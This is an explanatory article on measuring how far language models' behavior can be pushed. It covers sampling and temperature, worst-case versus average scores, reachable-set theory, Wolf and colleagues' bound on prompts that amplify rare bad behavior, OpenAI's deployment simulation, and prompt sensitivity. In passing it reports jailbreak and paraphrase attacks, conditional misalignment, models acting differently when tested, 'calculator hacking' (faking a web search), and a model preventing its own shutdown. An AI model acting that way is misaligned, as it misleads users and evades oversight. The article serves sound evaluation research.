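# Measuring the Range of Behaviors a Language Model Can Be Pushed Into

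## Why an average hides what a model can be made to do

A language model is a program that takes text and continues it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training in following instructions. Developers, governments and outside researchers evaluate these models by sending them a collection of inputs, scoring the outputs and usually reporting an average, such as the share of harmful requests refused or mathematics problems solved. That average describes typical behavior on the inputs tested. It doesn't measure how much the same model's behavior changes when a user rewords the request, tries again a hundred times or connects new tools. A growing body of work measures this range directly by testing which behaviors people can push a model into, by what means, with what resources and with what probability.

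### From a prompt to a probability

A language model handles its input text, the prompt, as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step gives the probability of the whole answer. So a prompt fixes a probability distribution over complete answers, and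 the answer a user sees is one draw from it.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union), warns that outputs still vary at this setting, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Testers also can't always choose the temperature. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7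 and 4.8.

Most deployed models also receive a system prompt, a text that the developer or operator silently places before the user's message to set the model's role and rules. The one for Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. As far as the probabilities are concerned, the prompt is everything the model receives: system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and latest message. A tester may not know all of it. *Dating the Model* (2026) *Dating the Model* (2026)

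 traces some of the variation between test runs to the current date, which some services insert into the system prompt unseen, so that the same test on two days puts two different prompts to the model.

An attempt is one output drawn for one prompt, and a grader decides whether that output shows the behavior under test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code-based graders, which are cheap and repeatable but reject good answers in an unexpected form, from language-model graders, which can handle free text but need to be checked against human judgment. Human graders set the standard but are slow and expensive. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one attempt shows the behavior. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the answers the grader would flag.

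### Two models with the same average

Suppose a tester has a large pool of harmful prompts and two models. Model A has a 1% chance of complying with each prompt. Model B always complies with 1% of the prompts and never with the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the expected compliance rate is 1% for both, so the models would look equally safe if the tester reported only averages.

Repeated attempts show how the models differ. Model A refuses a single attempt with probability 0.99, so it refuses 100 independent attempts in a row on a given prompt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It therefore complies at least once on about 63% of prompts.

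| Attempts per prompt | Model A: prompts with at least one compliance | Model B: prompts with at least one compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

Model B is safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Someone who wants a particular harmful answer from Model A needs about 100 attempts on average, whatever the request. With Model B, most people fail, but anyone who learns of a prompt that works succeeds on the first try and can share it. Limiting retries makes Model A harder to misuse but does not help with Model B. A developer who finds Model B's bad prompts can block them, but finding them is hard. A tester who draws 100 prompts at random has a 37% chance of missing all the bad ones, and repeating those 100 prompts will not reveal the problem.

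Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, make the same point in general form for questions with right answers. If *a* is the probability of success on one question, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *a*ᵏ. Averaging each over the questions gives two scores for the model. (Their *a* is the share of equivalent wordings of a question that the model answers correctly, rather than the share of repeated draws, but the algebra is the same.) At two attempts, the two scores add up to twice the mean, so if two models have equal means, the one that scores higher on "at least one" scores lower on "all" by the same amount. Model A scores 1.99% on "at least one" and 0.01% on "all", while Model B scores 1% on both.

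Such reversals are common among real models. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal means over five attempts. In 53% of the pairs, the model that scored higher when one success was enough scored lower when all five attempts had to succeed. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had means within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher when all five attempts had to succeed and 9.3 points lower when one success was enough.

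For refusal, real models lie somewhere between A and B. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 configurations that combined four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). A grader labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label never changed on 68% of prompts, as in Model B, and changed at least once on the other 32%. It changed on nearly nine in ten copyright requests but on none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Some of this variation comes from the grader, since a second grader put the share of changing prompts for the same model at 27%. The four models Larsen tested are also all small.

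### Prompt, draw and system

A model's behavior can differ between two runs because the prompt differed, because random sampling gave a different output, or because someone changed the system. To attribute a difference to one of these, a tester has to keep the other two fixed.

Faghih and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary with the wording of a question and how much they vary by chance. Four models answered each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording, at a fixed temperature. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two answers to different wordings of the same question. Wording mattered more than chance in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that Phi-4 scores 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of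 school mathematics problems, but 38.2% if it must solve a problem in every wording tested and 99.2% if any one wording is enough. Those extremes depend on how many wordings the testers tried, because each additional wording can only lower the "every" figure and raise the "any" figure.

Harmless-looking changes in wording can also affect how likely a model is to refuse a harmful query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model paraphrase 309 harmful queries 25 times each, with no attempt at trickery. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from below one in a million with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst paraphrase.

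Whether the prompt or the repeated draw matters more depends on the behavior. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts account for 36% of the variance in the quality of creative output and repeated draws for 11%, but for the quantity of output the shares are 4% and 34%. Most of the rest comes from the choice of model. When a behavior varies more between draws than between prompts, anyone who tests only one draw per prompt will mistake a good deal of random variation for an effect of the prompt.

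Changes to the system include fine-tuning, tools, filters, temperature and the software that runs the model as an agent. Prompting leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training that alters the weights, so it can shift the distribution of answers for every prompt at once. Temperature controls how much random sampling affects the answer. When Larsen varied only the seed, Llama 3.1 8B's label changed on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Hardware can also affect results. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent benchmark, with different amounts of computing resources, it found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least. A measured range therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration, and someone with access to the weights may be able to push the model into a much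 wider range of behaviors.

### The arithmetic of scale

Small probabilities matter because deployed models answer so many queries. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. On average, it fails once a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it is 99.9%. The daily figure matches Model A's 63% because the chance of at least one success is always close to 1 − 1/*e* when the number of attempts is the reciprocal of a small probability. A pre-deployment test of 1,000 queries would have had about one chance in a thousand of producing the failure. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this difference in scale as a major difficulty for evaluation, since tests may cover thousands of examples while a deployed model may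 process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, the same failure rate means about 1,000 failures daily.

The difference between Models A and B does not affect this calculation. If a million people each send one prompt drawn independently from the same traffic, failures are equally likely whether every prompt fails one time in a million or one prompt in a million always fails. The average is therefore the right figure for forecasting how often failures occur in ordinary use. But it has to be an average over ordinary prompts, which a benchmark of harmful requests does not provide. Developers get closer to it by resampling real conversations. The forecast also becomes unreliable once people retry after a refusal or copy a prompt that worked for someone else.

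Frequency doesn't measure severity either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a success rate counts a formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

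### Which edge of the range matters

The International Network's guide recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. What counts as the worst case depends on the test.

In a test of refusal, the model's worst answer is the one that matters. A person seeking help with a crime can discard 99 refusals and use the one answer that complied, so the relevant figure is the chance that the model complies at least once across all the prompts and retries that person could try.

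A test of dangerous capabilities is meant to find the best performance a capable and persistent user could get out of the model, so a low score may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. However, counting a task as solved after at least one success can overstate the danger. If a model produces one correct design among 100 and the user cannot tell which it is, the user has gained much less than the score suggests. Ordinary customers care instead about how reliably the model succeeds. According to Anthropic's guide to agent testing, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time completes three tasks out of three only about 42% of the time.

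Tests of personas and values need to push a model in both directions and measure how far its answers move from the ones it gives uninstructed. A model whose answers average out as politically neutral might stay neutral under any instruction, or it might move to the far left or far right on request, possibly much further one way than the other. The limits of this range have definite values only once the tester specifies which inputs are allowed and how probable a behavior must be to count as reachable.

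## Stating which range is to be measured

Two testers can measure different ranges for the same model if only one writes the system prompt, or if only one counts a behavior that appears once in a thousand attempts. Five choices determine which range a test measures: the allowed inputs, the budget, the behavior and its severity scale, the probability at which a behavior counts as reachable, and the summary figure. A tester should fix all five before seeing any outputs, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can make almost any model look safe or dangerous, even unintentionally.

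### Five choices to fix in advance

The prompt space is the set of allowed inputs, and the result applies only to those inputs. It may or may not include system prompts, earlier conversation turns, uploaded documents and other languages. Leaving out one kind of input can hide a behavior completely. For example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, even praising Nazis. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and adding text to the bad examples that presents the behavior as permitted. After any of these, the model may show no misbehavior in standard evaluations but still misbehave when the prompt contains certain contextual cues. Excluding those cues from the prompt space will make the measured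 range much narrower.

The budget should match the resources of whoever the tester is worried about, such as ten attempts through a chat window for a casual user, or a month of expert work with access to the weights for a well-funded group.

The behavior needs a rule that a grader can apply, and usually a severity scale. "Gives dangerous chemistry advice" could cover anything from a textbook fact to complete working instructions, and a model may give everyone the fact without ever giving anyone the instructions.

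Whether a behavior counts as reachable depends on the probability threshold together with the allowed inputs and the number of attempts. Rewording one query from Angell and colleagues raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from below one in a million to 0.19. With a threshold of 1%, the harmful answer is reachable only if the tester allows paraphrases. With a threshold of 50%, it is unreachable in a single attempt even with paraphrases, but reachable in four, because four attempts at the worst paraphrase succeed at least once with probability 0.57.

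The last choice is which summary figure to report. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts from a reference distribution, an explicit probability distribution over prompts, and gives each a severity score between 0 and 1. If 900 score 0, 90 score 0.2, nine score 0.6 and one scores 0.9, the mean is 0.024.

| Summary figure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest score among the tested prompts | 0.9 |
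| Quantile (here the 99th percentile) | Smallest score that at least 99% of prompts do not exceed | 0.2 |
| Exceedance curve | For each threshold, the share of prompts that score at or above it | 10% at 0.2, 1% at 0.6, 0.1% at 0.9 |
| Width between two directions | Mean score when pushed up minus mean score when pushed down | Requires two further tests |

The maximum, like the extremes across wordings, depends on how many prompts the tester tried, while quantiles and exceedance curves depend on the reference distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a model's tail by the model, the metric and the prompt distribution together. The same model has a different tail on customer-service questions than on requests from hackers. An exceedance curve from 1,000 prompts contains no information about events rarer than about one in a thousand, unless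 the tester extrapolates with extreme-value methods.

Width suits traits with two poles. Suppose a model scores 0.1 on a political scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right) without instructions, −0.7 when told to argue from the left and 0.3 when told to argue from the right. The width, which is the distance between the two instructed scores, is 1.0, but the model moved 0.8 to the left of its baseline and only 0.2 to the right. Reports of the width should therefore include the baseline. A steerability index starts from the distances the model moved in each direction.

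### The reachable set

With these choices fixed, the behaviors that pass the threshold form the reachable set. Write *U* for the allowed prompts, Pr(*b* | *u*) for the elicitation probability of behavior *b* at prompt *u*, and θ for the threshold. Then

R_θ(*U*) = { *b* : Pr(*b* | *u*) ≥ θ for at least one *u* in *U* }.

Allowing more prompts can only add behaviors to the set, and raising the threshold can only remove them.

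The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies which states an operator can steer a machine into. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal definition for language models. It started with all the sentences a model can generate from a given first token, but found this set too broad to be of interest. Softmax gives every token some probability, so at a high enough temperature random sampling can in principle produce any sequence. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The paper therefore added a probability threshold and restricted the set to "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that someone could assemble from text on the internet.

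They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model almost certain to produce it, and they conclude that well-trained chat models are controllable. That conclusion assumes that prompts and outputs correspond one to one in meaning, so that some prompt exists for every meaning. They considered this assumption the most fragile part of their analysis and impossible to test at the time. Their own experiments tested whether models can judge human preferences, not whether prompts can steer them.

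A probability threshold removes sentences that appear only by luck, but not sentences that the model repeats at a user's request. A chat model will usually repeat almost any sentence when asked, with a probability close to one. If quoting is allowed, nearly every sentence is reachable, and the reachable set is no evidence of the model's own tendencies.

A limit on prompt length helps because a short prompt cannot contain a long output. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt produces exactly one output. There are about 65,536 times as many eleven-token sequences as prompts of up to ten tokens, so those prompts can produce fewer than one in 65,000 of the eleven-token outputs. Testers can also ban quoting outright, or score only behavior that the prompt cannot supply, such as solving a problem correctly when the prompt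 leaves out the answer.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, limited the number of added tokens so that a tester could estimate the reachable set. They placed up to *k* extra tokens in front of passages from Wikipedia and searched for tokens that would make a chosen target the model's most probable next token. A model is *k*-ε controllable on a collection of passages and targets if at most a share ε of the targets cannot be reached with up to *k* extra tokens. The definition excludes cases where the user writes the output for the model, but it allows the extra tokens to include the target, so in some successes the model may only be copying the target from the prompt.

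Even so, some tokens that the model had ranked among the least likely became the most likely after at most four tokens were added. Among the targets that Bhargava and colleagues reached, initial rank had almost no bearing on how many added tokens were needed. An output's low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore poor evidence that no short prompt can produce it. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. In such a layer, *k* added tokens of bounded size can offset the influence of the existing text only by an amount proportional to *k*, which makes some targets unreachable. The proof does not cover a whole model.

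Later work has moved from single tokens to whole behaviors. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that bring out a specified behavior. The trained models reached an attack success rate of 100% on a subset of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that for all but a negligible set of possible weights, any given output of a GPT-style network can be produced by some input. Their proof treats inputs as continuous vectors, whereas a chat user can enter only tokens, and it doesn't show how to find the input or how much work that would take.

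*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) analyzes the opposite case, in which the allowed prompts are too limited to induce some tasks, and derives the user's resulting minimum loss. The two results are compatible because they apply to different sets of allowed inputs.

### How a prompt amplifies a rare behavior

Safety training usually makes a bad behavior rare without removing it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can make the behavior common again, however rare training has made it.

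They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt works like evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, a prompt *s* multiplies the odds of the bad component, α/(1 − α), by the ratio P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*). If the bad component is far more likely than the good one to write a given text, putting that text in the prompt shifts the model toward the bad component, even when α is tiny.

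The theorem needs two further assumptions. Each sentence drawn from P₋ must raise the logarithm of that ratio by more than some fixed amount β on average, however long the text already is. And the expected score of P₋ must stay at or below some negative value γ after every possible prompt. Then there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε.

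This result is worrying because the prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives five sentences at the low end of the log 1/α range and seven at the high end, even though the bad component has about 160,000 times less weight at the high end. Other defenses also increase the required length but don't prevent the attack. If the developer draws 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence at β = 5. A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

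The theorem assumes that a model's distribution is a mixture of two parts that remain distinguishable at every length, and that the bad part remains bad in every context. The mixture itself assumes almost nothing, since any distribution can be split in two, but the other two conditions are demanding. People often shorten the theorem to "any behavior with nonzero probability can be triggered", which leaves out these assumptions. Softmax gives every cruel sentence a nonzero probability, but that doesn't mean the model contains a component that would stay cruel whatever came before. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to establish whether real models decompose this way.

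Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so their experiment used a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to show the negative side of "agreeableness". They fed sentences from the copy to the original model, whose behavior turned negative after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicted. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This is good evidence for the mechanism on a mild trait, but much weaker evidence about behaviors that developers train hard against, such as giving help with weapons. *Blink of an eye* (2025) supports the same mechanism with a related theory, in which a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) occurs when the unaligned component assigns the current text a much higher probability than the aligned one does.

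The theorem also applies only to the score of the next sentence. A model can produce a hostile sentence without knowing enough to give a detailed, correct and dangerous answer. The formula for prompt length is the most useful part for a tester, because if a long enough prompt can bring out a behavior, the length required is more informative than whether the behavior is possible.

### Estimating a controllable set

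Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, offer a general procedure that works without access to a model's weights. It estimates a reachable set for each of many conversation openings and then finds the outcomes that those sets share. Their test of formality in three small language models shows the steps:

1. Choose a measurable attribute and divide its scale into bins. A classifier scores formality from 0 to 1, and a tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins.
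2. Draw a conversation opening at random. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the openings.
3. Draw a formality level at random, ask the model for a story at that level and score the result. If it misses, tell the model whether it was too formal or too informal and let it try again, for up to five turns.
4. Repeat step 3 with new levels. The final scores, each widened by the tolerance, form the estimated reachable set for that opening.
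5. Repeat the process for many openings and keep only the levels that the model reached from all of them. This intersection is the estimated controllable set.

The number of requests in step 4 follows from a short calculation. If a bin receives at least a share *p* of the outcomes, then *m* independent requests all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *N* bins, the chance of missing any such bin is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

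*m* ≥ log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*),

and at least *N* requests in any case. Ten bins with *p* and δ both at 0.05 require 104 requests. This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee: it holds with probability 1 − δ, and it ignores bins that receive less than a share *p*. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 scored answers as the truth. Over 200 repetitions, samples of 104 met the promised 95% confidence, and about 40 would have been enough.

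The number of requests needed rises quickly as *p* falls. Eight bins with *p* = 0.001 require 5,073 requests. A worked example in *GenCtrl* gives 2,204, apparently because it mixes base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 requests, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%.

A level belongs to the true controllable set if the model can reach it from a large enough share of openings (90% in the experiments). A second bound gives the number of openings needed to keep the weight of wrongly included levels small. At the settings used for formality, the two bounds together require roughly 60 openings and 12,500 conversations per model.

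The guarantee leaves out much of what a safety tester cares about. The share *p* is taken over randomly drawn requests, so it isn't the elicitation probability of any one prompt. With *p* = 0.05, the guarantee does not cover an output that one request in 50 produces every time, even though anyone who knew that request could get the output at will. If the model also samples its answers at random, *p* combines variation between requests with variation between answers to the same request, so it cannot be used to distinguish Model A from Model B. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen requests, openings and scorer. *GenCtrl* therefore measures what a given kind of request does, and a determined adversary may be able to produce outputs outside the measured range.

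Taking the intersection can make the range look too small. Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate never omits a level that belongs in the controllable set, but a level that the model can reach from 95% of openings would remain in the intersection of 60 random openings only about 5% of the time. A small controllable set can therefore reflect failures from a few openings. SmolLM3-3B, for example, was highly accurate on average when asked for an odd or an even number, yet did not count as controllable on that task.

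The results vary sharply with the prompt, the task and the model. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the whole formality scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B also covered both odd and even numbers, but it covered only 7% of the range when asked to write sentences with a given average word length, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B. In the Qwen family, coverage of the formality scale grew with model size up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested, so these failures may be less common in today's much more capable models.

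A model can also cover a range without following instructions within it. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level of color saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level delivered was below 0.1, so users had almost no control over which level they got.

### One model, three ranges

The experiments by Bhargava and colleagues show how much the rule for choosing target tokens can matter. They changed only this rule between experiments. In each one, they tried to make the target Falcon-7b's most probable next token by adding at most ten tokens.

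| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the Wikipedia passage | 97.16% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely | 89.39% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the model's whole ranking | 46.43% |

The first figure suits someone who wants to know whether short prompts can steer a model toward ordinary text. It does not show that a prompt can make the model output almost anything, because the search found no prompt for more than half of the targets drawn from the whole ranking. The third figure suits a safety tester, who worries about outputs the model would almost never give unprompted. All three figures are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prompt that works.

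## Choosing the prompts: sampling and searching

Testers can run only a small fraction of the prompts in any realistic prompt space, so how they choose prompts determines what the result means. They mainly replay real conversations, reword a fixed task, have a model write scenarios around a behavior, or search for the prompts that produce the most extreme behavior. Testers can use replayed conversations to forecast how often users will encounter a problem. Searching finds much worse behavior but doesn't show how often it will occur.

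### Replaying real conversations

A developer about to replace one chat model with another already has a good sample of what people will type, namely the conversations they had with the old model. OpenAI uses these in a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
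2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any finds to the list, fix a grader for each kind of misbehavior, and take the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat. They tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviors, such as misstating what a tool returned. For GPT-5.4, they revised their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

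They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The collection covers nine of the content categories. The other forecast assumed that every rate would be the same as for the previous model.

Three launches and those nine categories give 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%). Challenging Prompts predicted it in seven (54%), about what chance would give. Over all 27 cases, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

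The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that puts the common categories above the rare ones will correlate well. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

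The simulation came closer than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse under a rule that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance. They point out that it did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed.

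The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from the environment, and without them the worst would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably fix much of this, but a developer who had relied on the forecast would have greatly underestimated the problem. The audit in step 3 has a better record, though a short one. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of the simulated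 replies would have found it before release.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and other things outside the conversation. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model, the simulator, imitated the tools' responses. A judge model then had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

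The method can miss very rare behaviors. Williams and colleagues designed their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to catch any new behavior with a rate of at least 0.003%. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred ten times. A behavior with a rate of 0.003% should occur about 20 times, and is very unlikely to occur fewer than ten times. OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the limit for measuring a rate by simulation.

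Models rarely recognize the simulation as a test, which matters because some behave differently when they know they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations from each conventional test in the comparison.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time. The age of the conversations probably accounts for part of the lost accuracy. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than between successive models, which is a reason to replay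 the most recent conversations available.

A replay therefore estimates what share of the new model's replies will show a behavior if people use it as they used the old one. The estimate does not cover people who set out to break the model, or uses that only the new model makes possible.

### Rewording a fixed task

Testers can also start from a fixed task, such as a benchmark question, and change only its presentation. The spread in scores indicates how much the result depends on the wordings and formats tried. It doesn't predict the rate of a behavior in real use, because nobody knows how often people choose each wording.

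In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that small changes in prompt formatting could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case. The median spread for GPT-3.5 in the same work was 6.4 points across 53 tasks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 6.5 million instances on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). PromptEval, also from 2024, estimates the whole distribution of a model's accuracy across prompts so that testers don't have to rely on a single prompt.

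Some of the reported variation across prompts comes from how answers are graded. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a strict grader that recognizes equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model judge's.

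Whether newer models still vary depends on what the tester changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
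|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Extra quotation marks or line breaks hurt the small Llama model badly but barely affected the two commercial ones, while typos and similar noise hurt all four. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise reports that sensitivity falls as models within a family get larger. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their figures include some random variation. GPT-5 would probably have done better with more time to reason.

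Reasoning models can be very stable on clean text. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using a bare prompt, one that assigned an expert role and a method, and one that limited the answer to a letter. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%. Accuracy that high has little room to vary, but two small models that scored around 60% also varied by no more than 1.5 points. Three prompts are a narrow test of stability.

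A model's average accuracy can stay stable across wordings even when its answers to individual questions change. Suppose a model answers question *i* correctly in a share *aᵢ* of wordings. The variance in its correctness is then the variance of *aᵢ* between questions, which reflects difficulty, plus the average of *aᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*), which reflects changes in correctness across wordings of the same question. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance to such changes in most open models, and more than a quarter in the commercial models. When Hua and colleagues had human graders judge the answers, correctness stayed the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions, even though the models' average accuracy hardly changed.

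Answers varied much more in *The Wording Effect*, which tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. On average, the share of problems a model solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every wording. Stronger models lost more from rewording than they gained, partly because a model that scores 95% on the original wording can gain at most five points.

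A handful of templates and a good grader will therefore usually give a tester a trustworthy average for a strong model. But the tester has to reword a particular request many times to learn whether it is safe in every wording.

### Scenarios written by a model

Some behaviors rarely come up in ordinary conversations and don't fit a benchmark question. Few users, for example, put a model in a position to prevent its own shutdown. Testers can describe such a behavior to another model and have that model invent situations where the behavior could occur.

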